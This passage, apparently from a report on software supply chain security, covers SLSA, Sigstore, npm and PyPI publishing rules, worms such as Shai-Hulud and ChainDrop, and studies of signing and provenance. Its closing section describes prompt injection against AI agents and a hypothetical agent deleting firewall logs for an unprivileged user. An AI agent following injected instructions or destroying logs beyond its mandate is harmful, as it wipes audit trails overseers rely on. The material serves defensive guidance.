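| 2 | Version control, and a hosted build service that signs the provenance | No help | Exposes the altered script if customers check |
| 3 | A fresh, isolated environment for each build, and provenance that developers cannot forge | Makes the attack harder | As level 2 |
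| 4 | Review of every change by two people, a build cut off from outside inputs and, where possible, a reproducible one | Exposes the backdoor if someone rebuilds the program elsewhere | As level 2 |

Codecov is the easier case. The attacker had a key to the storage from which customers downloaded the script, but that key gave no control over a build service, so the attacker could not have produced a signed record for the altered script. Customers would still have had to look for the record, and few had checked the script against Codecov's checksums.

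At SolarWinds, the attackers controlled the build server itself. A level 2 record would have listed the clean source code and carried a valid signature, even though the finished program contained a backdoor. Level 3 would have helped more, because the attackers' tool stayed on the server until the next Orion build, and it could not have done so in an environment that exists for only one build. But intruders who reached the system that creates those environments could have reinstalled the tool for each build. Only the rebuilding at level 4 removes the need to trust a single build system.

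Few projects could meet level 4. Version 1.0, released in April 2023, kept three levels for builds and postponed the requirements on source code, including two-person review. As a result, a project could reach the highest level even if one person could change its code without review. Version 1.2 restored two-person review in late 2025 as the top level of a separate scale for source code.

### Sigstore

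Provenance must be signed, and signing had always required developers to protect a private key for years. Sigstore, which the Linux Foundation announced with Google, Red Hat and Purdue University on 9 March 2021, removes that requirement.

To sign a file with Sigstore, a developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. The developer's computer creates a temporary key, and Sigstore's certificate service issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to the account. The computer signs the file and deletes the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log where anyone can add entries but nobody can delete them unnoticed. A user later checks that the file matches the signature, that the certificate names the expected account and that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

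An automated build can use Sigstore in the same way, with the build's identity in place of a person's. According to Adventures in Nodeland, a blog on JavaScript development, npm uses Sigstore this way to confirm that a particular identity built and published a package on a particular build platform.

Sigstore discards each signing key after use, which prevents the kind of key theft that Fedora feared in 2008. The risk moves to the signer's account, because anyone who takes it over can sign as its owner. The public log helps only if the owner or someone else is watching it.

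### Log4Shell and the money

On 9 December 2021, a flaw became public in Log4j, a Java component that records what a program does. Log4j treated certain text in the messages it recorded as an instruction to fetch and run code from another computer. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record one line, for example by typing it into a login form or a game's chat window. The flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, received the highest possible severity score.

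Log4Shell came from a mistake by Log4j's volunteer maintainers, not from tampering, so it was not a supply chain attack in the sense used for SolarWinds. But organisations all over the world spent weeks finding out whether they used Log4j, which was often several layers down in their software's dependencies. Because an SBOM lists a program's components, Log4Shell was a much better argument for SBOMs than SolarWinds, the attack that had put them into the executive order.

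The White House held a meeting on open-source security on 13 January 2022, 35 days after the disclosure of the Log4j flaw. Anne Neuberger brought together federal agencies, companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j. They discussed how to prevent flaws, find them sooner and distribute fixes faster, but the meeting imposed no duties.

OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation presented a plan at a second meeting in Washington on 12 May 2022, the first anniversary of the executive order. The plan had ten parts, including training for developers, audits of widely used components, digital signatures and wider use of SBOMs. Its estimated cost was about $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged a little over $30 million, roughly a fifth of the total.

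OpenSSF does not seem to have published how much it eventually raised of the $150 million, or what it spent on each part of the plan. Some money did reach maintainers through a related project, Alpha-Omega, which Google and Microsoft started in February 2022 with $5 million. Alpha-Omega has paid for security staff at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. The plan is best counted as a written norm with partial funding.

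### Compulsory two-factor login

GitHub, which bought npm in 2020, announced on 15 November 2021 that maintainers of popular npm packages would have to use two-factor login (GitHub, 2021). It cited the takeovers of ua-parser-js on 22 October and of coa and rc on 4 November, in which attackers got into maintainers' accounts and published malicious versions of the packages. GitHub said its staff had detected and dealt with some recent takeovers in as little as ten minutes, but that detection did not solve the underlying problem of poorly secured accounts.

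In the same announcement, GitHub disclosed a flaw that two-factor login would not have fixed. Until early November, an attacker could have published a new version of any npm package without permission, because one part of the registry checked permission for the package named in the web address while another published under the name inside the uploaded file. GitHub fixed this within six hours of a researcher's report. Its records went back only to September 2020, so it could not rule out earlier abuse.

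GitHub brought in compulsory login by stages, starting with the packages on which most others depend.

| Date | Who had to use two-factor login on npm |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2022 | Maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents |
| 31 May 2022 | Maintainers of the top 500 |
| From 1 November 2022 | Maintainers of every package with more than 1 million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents |

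The dates come from GitHub's notices, the last two from *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) and *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022). GitHub's *Enrolling all npm publishers in enhanced login verification* (2021) introduced a weaker safeguard for other maintainers, which emails a one-time code to people who log in without a second factor. After a trial that winter, GitHub planned to extend it to all accounts on 1 March 2022.

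GitHub does not appear to have published the share of packages that these rules covered. The nearest figure is the share of npm users with two-factor login, which *GitHub starts 2FA transition for all contributors* (Combs, 2022) put at 6.44% in May 2022, after the first stage. Downloads are heavily concentrated in a small share of packages, so the rule could protect much of what people install without applying to most accounts. It could also miss a new, obscure package like flatmap-stream, which carried the event-stream attack.

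PyPI started later but went further. In May 2022, an attacker took over a Python package called ctx by registering the expired domain of its maintainer's email address and resetting the password. That July, PyPI announced that maintainers of "critical" projects, the top 1% by downloads, would need two-factor login, and Google offered 4,000 free security keys. The maintainer of one such project, atomicwrites, deleted his package and uploaded it again to remove the label, which broke programs that relied on the deleted versions. He objected to new duties on software he had written for fun, much as Dominic Tarr had after the event-stream attack.

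PyPI kept its two-factor authentication requirement and announced in May 2023 that it would extend it to every account with a project, however small, by the end of the year. Stephane Robert's blog (2026) dates the universal rule to January 2024.

Both registries left a gap for automated builds, which cannot approve a login on a phone. Maintainers instead gave their builds a token, a long password that lets a program publish without a second factor. A thief who copied the token from the build system could publish too.

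### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. A maintainer first tells the registry which repository, and which release script in it, may publish the package. When that script runs, the build platform gives it a short-lived, signed statement of its identity. The registry accepts the upload if the statement matches what the maintainer registered. On npm, publishing this way also creates provenance automatically (GitHub, 2025).

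PyPI introduced trusted publishing, which replaces long-lived API tokens with short-lived credentials, in April 2023. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, followed that December, and npm only in July 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says that npm had intended to let adoption "grow organically" until attacks led it to change that plan.

### Shai-Hulud

Those attacks came in September 2025. First, someone tricked the maintainer Josh Junon with a fake security email and put malware into 18 of his packages. Junon had two-factor login, as the 2022 rule required, but it did not protect him because he typed his one-time code into the attacker's copy of npm's website. The damage was small. Decipher (2025) reports that the maintainers noticed within hours and that the attackers' wallets held only a couple of hundred dollars.

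A week later, attackers released a self-spreading program, or worm, which they called Shai-Hulud. Installing an infected package ran a script that searched the computer for passwords and tokens. If the script found an npm token, the worm used the token to publish infected versions of every package the victim controlled. The worm compromised 195 packages and published more than 500 malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*.

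GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September and published a plan eight days later. It would allow publishing only by hand with two-factor authentication, with a token that expired after seven days, or through trusted publishing. It would also replace typed codes with security keys and similar methods, which do not work on a fake website.

The rules that followed were milder and took effect more slowly. On 5 November, npm stopped issuing "classic" tokens, which had no expiry date. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) records that npm limited the newer tokens to 90 days, not seven. GitHub said in that notice that existing classic tokens would work until 19 November, but npm did not revoke them until 9 December, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). A second version of the worm spread in late November, between the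 two dates. It is unclear whether an earlier cut-off would have slowed the worm, since it could also use newer tokens.

GitHub also let maintainers mark a new token as able to bypass the second factor, an exception meant to keep their automated builds working. Much of GitHub's work on npm in 2026 went into withdrawing this exception. These tokens have been unable to add maintainers or create further tokens since 31 July 2026, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), and npm plans to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027.

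### Trivy and LiteLLM

In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a free tool that developers run during builds to check for known flaws. As in the Codecov attack, the compromised tool ran inside the build and could read the secrets stored there. The Daily Perspective's *Blockchain-Backed Worm Spreads Across npm as Supply Chain Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers stole developers' tokens this way and then released a worm that infected at least 47 npm packages.

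One of the projects that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, a Python component that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. Within days, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Its developers believed the publishing token had leaked through Trivy.

PyPI had required two-factor login for more than two years and had offered trusted publishing for almost three. The login rule did not stop someone with a stolen token. Trusted publishing would have left no long-lived token to steal, but PyPI did not require it. Even with trusted publishing, code running inside the build might have requested a short-lived token, as the next large attack on npm suggested.

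### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a JavaScript data-storage component downloaded more than 150 million times a week. Likhith (2026) reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity.

At 09:02 UTC the attacker added malicious files to keyv's source code, along with a fake test asserting that they were supposed to be there. A later change deleted the test. The attacker also changed the release script so that npm would offer the new version to everyone by default. After the attacker announced a release on GitHub, keyv's own release process built the package from the attacker's code and published it at 09:35 through trusted publishing, with valid provenance. Ten more packages from Wray's projects followed within an hour.

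Installing one of these versions ran a script that collected credentials for npm, GitHub, cloud services and AI coding tools. The worm then republished itself in other people's packages. By 13:20 it had reached another 433 packages, many in dozens of versions, bringing the total to 2,212 malicious releases across 444 packages.

The security company Aikido found at least 868 packages but only 1,381 versions, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* (the number in the headline is for versions, not packages). StepSecurity found fewer packages but more versions. Its count stops on the first day, which could explain the lower number of packages but not the higher number of versions, so the two companies probably counted in different ways.

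ChainDrop began through trusted publishing but spread mostly without it. Only the first 11 packages went out through Wray's release process. Likhith found that the worm republished the other 433 with credentials stolen from their owners, and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) also describes it as spreading with stolen npm credentials. An expert quoted in Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) said that the worm "keeps moving through trusted publishing workflows", which describes the start of the attack better than its later spread. But the worm could also request short-lived credentials from inside a victim's build, so some of the 433 may have gone out that way.

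The first 11 releases were half a percent of the malicious versions but accounted for most of the worm's potential reach. Likhith's figures for those packages' normal downloads add up to about 515 million a week, or more than 2 billion a month, and Aikido's estimate for all the affected packages was also about 2 billion.

### What valid provenance meant

The provenance of the malicious keyv release was accurate. It named the right repository, release script and exact version of the source code, but the attacker had written that version. In Likhith's words, provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized" (a commit is a recorded change to source code). A user who installed only packages with valid provenance would have accepted this release.

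GitHub had some warning, because in May 2026 a worm had spread through the TanStack project's packages, also with valid provenance and without a stolen npm token. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes the project's own review, which found that trusted publishing has "no per-publish review", so once a maintainer has set it up, any code that runs in the release process can publish.

Provenance still makes some attacks easier to spot. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a popular component for fetching data over the internet, from outside its usual build. Likhith writes that the missing provenance was the clearest sign of trouble. (He blames a stolen classic token, which seems unlikely because npm had revoked those in December. Adventures in Nodeland says that the attacker hijacked the maintainer's logged-in session.) With keyv, the provenance record led investigators directly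 to the malicious change. However, provenance cannot distinguish a maintainer from someone using the maintainer's account.

Staged publishing could have stopped the keyv release. npm had introduced this feature in May 2026, and it holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). The ChainDrop attacker had Wray's GitHub account but, as far as the published evidence shows, not his npm account. If keyv had used staged publishing, the release would have waited for a maintainer's approval. Two-person review, which SLSA dropped in 2023, would also have been an obstacle, but a project with one active maintainer cannot provide it.

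### Defences that arrived just before the worm

Several new defences were only days or weeks old when ChainDrop struck. Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop both relied on scripts that run automatically during installation. Version 12 of npm's installer, released on 8 July 2026, turned such scripts off by default (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). A developer using version 12 with its default settings would not have set off ChainDrop by installing keyv. But the change reached only people who had upgraded. pnpm, a rival installer, had made the same change 18 months earlier.

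Waiting a day to install new versions would also have avoided the malicious releases. npm had restored safe versions of all 11 of Wray's packages by 18:10 on the same day, less than nine hours after the first malicious release. Since April 2026, pnpm has by default blocked versions less than 24 hours old, according to Robert's blog. npm has offered a similar delay since February but leaves it off by default.

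Backstage, an open-source project for managing a company's software, had locked its components to fixed versions, as BitPay did after event-stream. ChainDrop still ran in Backstage's tests, because they created a new application each time and installed the latest versions. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for such builds, found no evidence that Backstage lost any credentials.

A week before the worm, GitHub had also announced that npm would scan new packages for malware before anyone could install them (GitHub, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). It is unclear whether the scanning was fully working by 4 August. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found four new packages carrying a worm byte-for-byte identical to one from May. That is hard to excuse, because known files are the easiest for a scanner to recognise. New malware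 is much harder to detect. People publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, and GitHub points out that even a 1% false-alarm rate would delay hundreds of legitimate releases.

### After ChainDrop

GitHub's next steps were optional for maintainers. On 3 September, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (GitHub, 2026) recommended that maintainers restrict trusted publishing to staged releases. Two weeks later, GitHub introduced tokens that can only stage a release (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, GitHub, 2026). It did not bring forward the January 2027 date.

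GitHub did tighten trusted publishing itself on 2 October, for a different reason. The security company Bloom found that npm identified a newly registered repository by its name until the first successful release. If the owner renamed or deleted the repository before then, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package. More than 1,500 packages were exposed, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). New registrations now expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes something. The change came 118 days after Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, compared with six hours for the publishing flaw of 2021.

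InfoQ (2026) criticises the overall pattern of making moderate protections automatic while leaving the strongest optional. It adds that npm has declined for a decade to let authors sign packages with their own keys, on the grounds that this would put contributors off. Such a signature might have made a difference with keyv, because the attacker controlled an account but perhaps not Wray's computer. However, the atomicwrites maintainer's response had shown that some volunteers resist when a registry asks more of them.

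### Were registries faster than governments?

| Incident and responder | First announcement | First binding rule | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, US government | 150 days (executive order) | 640 days (memorandum to agencies) | 1,273 days (first deadline for sellers' forms, withdrawn in 2026) |
| Log4Shell, OpenSSF | 154 days (funding plan) | None | None |
| ua-parser-js takeover, npm | 24 days | 102 days (top 100 packages) | 375 days (all high-impact packages) |
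| Shai-Hulud, npm | 8 days | 52 days (limits on tokens) | About 16 months (planned end of direct publishing with tokens that skip the second factor) |

On these figures, npm imposed its first binding rules six to twelve times faster than the US government. Its job was easier because GitHub owns the registry and could change it directly, starting with 100 packages, whereas OMB had to work through other agencies and wrote one rule for thousands of sellers.

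The length of the lag depends on which incident it is counted from. npm already offered two-factor login at the time of the ESLint takeover in July 2018, but it took about three and a half more years to reach the first stage of requiring it. The American government took almost exactly as long to get from SolarWinds to its first deadline for software sellers. The short lags followed incidents that repeated a known problem, for which the registry already had a remedy.

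The changes that registries made quickly were also mostly ones that required little work from maintainers. Ending direct publishing with bypass tokens will force many projects to rebuild their release process, and GitHub plans to do this about 16 months after Shai-Hulud. Nothing obliges GitHub to keep to that date, and it extended its seven-day limit on tokens to 90 days without having to consult anyone.

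## Did developers change what they do?

Signing is the easiest supply chain security practice to track over time, because signatures stay next to the files they belong to and anyone can count them. The counts suggest that most developers sign when a registry requires it, and that few others started because of the SolarWinds attack.

### Signing in four registries

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured signatures on about 475,000 packages from PyPI, Maven Central, Docker Hub and Hugging Face from January 2015 to December 2023. Docker Hub distributes programs packed with everything they need to run on a server, and Hugging Face distributes machine learning models.

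The four registries had very different signing policies. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing on 22 March 2018, and stopped supporting PGP signatures on 23 May 2023. Docker Hub offers a signing tool but does not require it, and Hugging Face has no stated policy.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Share of those signatures that were valid |
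|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Compulsory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged, then withdrawn | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The Hugging Face figures count recorded changes to models, because that is what developers sign there. Maven Central and PyPI used the same signing technology, so the difficulty of the tools cannot explain the gap between them. The obvious explanation is Maven Central's rule that packages must be signed.

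Maven Central's rule produced signatures, but more than a quarter of those from 2023 failed the check, almost always because of a problem with the public key, such as its being expired or missing. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as a failure even if its key had expired only after the signing. But in about one in six of the Maven Central cases with an expired key, the developer had signed after the expiry date. Presumably few users were checking signatures, or somebody would have complained.

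PyPI withdrew its old signatures for a similar reason. Neither PyPI nor its users could verify many of them (PyPI, 2024). PyPI replaced them with attestations, a form of provenance, and checks each one before accepting it.

### The SolarWinds test

Schorlemmer and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment to learn what makes developers sign their packages. They could not randomly assign developers to registries with different rules, so they used differences that already existed. They reasoned that a policy change at one registry should affect signing only there, while a famous attack should affect several registries at once.

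For each event, the researchers compared the share of files that developers signed each day before and after it, assuming that any effect would show within six months. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the event had no effect. They adjusted the p-values upwards, because running many tests makes a false alarm more likely, and treated only values below 0.01 as significant.

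The study listed three registry changes as possible influences, along with a dozen other events that were attacks, government documents or standards. After examining graphs of a separate sample, it applied this test to four of the events. It left out Hugging Face, where almost nobody signed.

| Event | PyPI | Maven Central | Docker Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI stops encouraging signatures, March 2018 | under 0.001* | 0.081 | 0.005* |
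| Break-in at Docker Hub, April 2019 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.021 |
| Docker Hub shows more about each package's origin, September 2019 | 0.971 | 0.971 | under 0.001* |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | 0.922 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

*Adjusted p-values; an asterisk marks those below 0.01.*

Signing fell on PyPI after the registry stopped encouraging it, and rose on Docker Hub after its website changed. The SolarWinds attack had no significant effect on signing in any registry studied. Schorlemmer and colleagues concluded that registry policy drives signing, not news of attacks, and wrote that they were "disturbed at the non-impact of signing events".

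The result for SolarWinds is less clear than that conclusion suggests. A value of 0.021 would pass the looser threshold of 0.05 that many researchers use, so the choice of threshold decided the answer on two of the three registries. But the differences on those two registries were small, and the test seems prone to false positives. It gave a significant result for the effect of PyPI's March 2018 change on Docker Hub, whose users had no reason to care about that change. Signing rates probably drift for many reasons, so two half-years will often differ regardless of what happened between them.

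The SolarWinds attack also had little room to affect signing on two of the registries. Maven Central required signatures, so nearly everyone there already signed, and PyPI had been playing down signatures for almost three years. Docker Hub was the only one of the three where developers could choose whether to sign and had a convenient tool for doing it, but signing there had been rising since early 2020, before the attack became public.

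Signing was also a poor defense against attacks like SolarWinds, where the backdoor carried a valid signature. A developer who had read carefully about the attack might have isolated the build servers instead, which no registry would record.

Six months is also a short window. It closed a month after the executive order and just before Google published SLSA, and the data end before the first federal deadline for software sellers in June 2024. The longer graphs, which run to the end of 2023, partly make up for this. They show no lasting rise in voluntary signing on any of the registries. On Docker Hub the increase ended in mid-2022, and the share for 2023 was below the nine-year average. The Docker Hub pattern also weakens the case that the 2019 website change had much effect, especially as signing did not rise sharply until some months after it.

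The comparison between Maven Central and PyPI is therefore the study's best evidence that rules matter. The study's evidence on SolarWinds supports only the narrower conclusion that the attack did not lead many developers to start signing voluntarily.

### Incidents that work through a rule

An incident can also change behaviour indirectly, by leading a registry, a government or a large customer to impose a rule that changes what developers do. Schorlemmer and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because their method attributes the whole change to the rule. For example, GitHub introduced compulsory two-factor login on npm after the ua-parser-js takeover of October 2021, but a six-month test starting on the day of the takeover would have ended before the rule reached the top 500 packages.

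The evidence that incidents lead registries to act comes largely from the registries themselves. GitHub cited the September 2025 attacks as its reason for tightening npm's rules. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub matches its 2026 changes to the techniques used in recent attacks. Several of these changes protect developers without requiring them to do anything. Since June, npm has blocked an important account from publishing for 72 hours after its holder changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code. Since July, Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's components, has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes.

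Interviews with companies support the same conclusion. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. Nine of them, from five organisations, reported that regulations and standards had influenced their use of practices other than signing, such as SBOMs. Only two of the nine linked this influence to signing. One interviewee described the collection of SBOMs as a response to "things like the executive order". SolarWinds thus seems to have changed what these teams did through the White House's executive order.

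Some companies signed their software because someone with power over them demanded it. One practitioner said that operating platforms would otherwise have blocked the company's programs. Another called signing a very high priority because a senior executive had to attest personally to the company's software and could be sued if the statement was wrong. The second practitioner may have meant CISA's form, but did not name it.

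The interviewees' own bad experiences had less effect. They described 18 failures, from unexploited flaws to deliberate attacks. Their teams fixed the immediate problem every time, but made broader security changes after only six of the failures and changed how they signed software after one. Kalu and colleagues recruited some interviewees through the organising committee of a cloud software conference, and most worked on security products or in security teams, so ordinary companies probably did less.

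The two-step explanation does not cover every change. Maven Central's rule is older than all the attacks described so far, and PyPI withdrew its signatures because they did not work, not because of an attack. A registry can also change habits without an outright rule. PyPI requires a second factor at login but lets users choose which kind. At the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had a kind that does not work on a fake website, according to PyPI (2025). By then PyPI had made the weaker kind, typed codes, less convenient by asking people who used them to confirm new logins by email.

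### SBOMs and SLSA

The executive order's influence on SBOMs is hard to see in open-source projects. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) describes an earlier search that found only 186 repositories providing an SBOM, on a site that hosts many millions, and a collection by Torres-Arias and colleagues that turned up 53. The search that found 186 looked for projects that used known SBOM tools, so it would have missed SBOMs made in other ways. In Maven Central the oldest published SBOM dates from 2019, and *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (2025) cites research that found limited but growing use. These findings don't show how many companies send SBOMs privately to their customers, which is the use the executive order was meant to encourage.

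Researchers have since begun to study the quality of SBOMs. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compares what SBOM standards specify with what the tools produce, and *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examines how complete and consistent GitHub's SBOMs are. Because GitHub can generate an SBOM for a project whose developers have never thought about SBOMs, the existence of one is becoming weak evidence that anyone follows the norm.

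SLSA has also spread slowly. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, 2024) reports that adoption is not widespread despite growing interest. Its analysis of 1,523 discussions from 233 GitHub repositories found that the main complaints were complicated implementation and unclear communication. These complaints can explain why adopters struggle, but they come from people who had at least looked at SLSA, so they don't show why most developers never tried it.

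### Provenance in 2025 and 2026

Developers have adopted provenance much more widely than the old signatures, mainly because trusted publishing includes it by default. npm maintainers who don't want it have to turn it off, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use the standard GitHub release script produce attestations automatically.

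When PyPI announced attestations in November 2024, 20 of the 360 top packages had uploaded them (*PyPI now supports digital attestations*). In 2025, 17% of all uploads included an attestation, compared with 0.2% for PGP signatures in 2023. Just over 20% of uploads in 2025 came through trusted publishing, so most developers who used it seem to have left attestations on, which is the default.

Counts for 2026 range from 2% to more than 50%, depending on which packages the researchers included.

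| What researchers counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|
| All packages on crates.io (for the Rust language), npm, PyPI and RubyGems, latest release, May 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases, September 2026 | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases, September 2026 | 51.4% |

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) gives the low figures, and *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the higher ones. Registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years, which lowers the overall share. The higher figures are more relevant to what people install today, but about half of the popular, active npm packages still had no provenance three years after npm began to support it.

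Maven Central allows an unusually clean comparison between a compulsory practice and an optional one, because the same developers face both. They must sign with PGP, and 99% of the packages Santos-Grueiro sampled had a PGP signature. They may also add a Sigstore signature, which avoids the trouble with expired keys, but only 0.1% of the sampled releases had one.

Some maintainers had reasons to hold off on trusted publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, judged that the method was not ready for critical projects and would not have prevented attacks such as Shai-Hulud. Someone with a token could still publish a release of a package that used it, and maintainers of hundreds of packages had to set up each one by hand.

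Projects do not always keep up a practice after adopting it. LiteLLM, the Python component that attackers compromised in March 2026, adopted attestations after the attack, yet Santos-Grueiro counted 56 harmless releases without them within 90 days of the incident. Of 188 packages on several registries that had published stable releases with provenance or attestations, 19 later published one without.

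### Who checks?

A signature or provenance record protects a user only if someone checks it. Ten of the practitioners Kalu and colleagues interviewed considered signing a strong guarantee of where software came from. Only three verified their colleagues' signatures, and none verified outside contributors'. One, whose company signed everything it shipped, knew of no customer who checked the signatures.

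Developers can instead let software check where a release came from. In November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, added an optional setting that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the setting turned on.

The setting stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing at their latest version. In 14 of these cases, the cause was a single 2023 security fix for semver, a component that compares version numbers. A maintainer had published the fix by hand, without provenance, and the check could not distinguish this from an attack. Users who tire of such warnings may well turn the setting off.

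### Do the practices prevent attacks?

No published study seems to show that packages whose developers follow these practices are compromised less often. The largest studies instead count known vulnerabilities, most of which developers introduced by accident.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of vulnerabilities reported in packages with their grades from OpenSSF's Scorecard, a program that grades projects on practices such as reviewing changes and publishing a security policy. The grades explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and packages with better grades had more reported vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that people look harder for flaws in well-run, popular projects.

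Zahan and Williams's *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025), a later study with far more data, reversed the result. It examined about 146,000 npm packages and accounted for each project's age, size and popularity. Packages with better grades tended to have fewer open vulnerabilities and to update outside components faster. This is useful evidence for code review and regular maintenance, but the study had to leave out signed releases because Scorecard found no conclusive evidence either way for 97.7% of the projects.

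Comparisons between adopters and other projects are also skewed because careful projects adopt provenance, and they would have been easier to verify without it. Solarin and colleagues measured this effect by trying to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and comparing the results with what the registries distribute. Packages with provenance did better by 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points, but most of that advantage remained when the researchers ignored the provenance records and rebuilt the same packages from other clues. The records themselves added at most 3.6 points. A simple count of compromises among adopters could mislead in the same way.

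*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) instead works out on paper what each framework would have done against the SolarWinds attack, the Log4j flaw and the XZ Utils attack. XZ Utils is a compression tool used in many versions of Linux, and the attack on it resembled the one on event-stream. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan spent months sending in useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept help. Jia Tan gained publishing rights and added a backdoor in February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, exposed the backdoor the next month after noticing that something was running slowly.

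The researchers listed the tasks that would have countered the attackers' techniques and checked which frameworks included them.

| Framework | Share of useful tasks included: SolarWinds | Log4j | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF and the executive order | 51% | 53% | 59% |
| CISA's self-attestation form | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| SLSA | 8% | 9% | 7% |

SLSA's low scores are a little unfair. It deals almost entirely with builds, and the method gives it no extra credit for the fact that one well-placed build control could have stopped the whole SolarWinds attack. More worryingly, all ten frameworks in the study left out some measures, including financial support for open-source maintainers. Hamer and colleagues ranked the tasks that would have helped most, and the top three were ordinary security measures: limiting each person's access, monitoring systems and controlling traffic at the edge of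 the network.

Santos-Grueiro's data on actual attacks come closest to a test of whether provenance protects packages. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026, 17.5% had an earlier release published with provenance or through trusted publishing. That is lower than the share among active npm packages in 2026, but the difference is very weak evidence of protection, because many of the attacks happened when provenance was rarer and two campaigns account for about half of the packages in the 17.5%.

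In the same data, pnpm's provenance check would have caught at most 12% of the 4,229 malicious versions, mainly because most of the packages had no earlier evidence to compare with. Another 119 versions came through the projects' own trusted publishing, and the check would have accepted them all. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI that used stolen credentials. The check would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence of their own.

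Provenance helps after an attack. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Martin-Jones says in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that investigators could trace the attack because the project used trusted publishing and attestations.

In the 12 reconstructed attacks, waiting before installing new releases would have prevented more harm than checking provenance. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay 40. A delay requires nothing from maintainers, which may be why pnpm and Dependabot could make it the default so quickly. But it relies on someone else finding the malware in the meantime, and it would not have helped against event-stream, whose malicious code went unnoticed for weeks.

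## Which AI agent safety practices existed before July 2026?

By June 2026, the makers of AI agents were in much the same position as software companies in November 2020. Experts had described the main safety practices, a minority of developers followed them, and very few rules required them. Agents had already deleted people's data and helped attackers, though on a small scale.

An agent that can run commands, edit files or send email can cause harm by misunderstanding its task. An outsider can also mislead it with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

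### Six ways to limit an agent

IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, advises companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to enforce limits on an agent's permissions through access controls instead of written instructions. For example, a shop might give an agent access to customers' emails and let it look up orders and pay small refunds, but give its account no right to read the payroll. The agent then could not open the payroll even if it disregarded an instruction not to.

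The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from five countries, six agencies in all, describes what can happen without such limits. In one hypothetical example, a company gives an agent write access to every file on its computers so that the agent can install updates. Someone without special privileges asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

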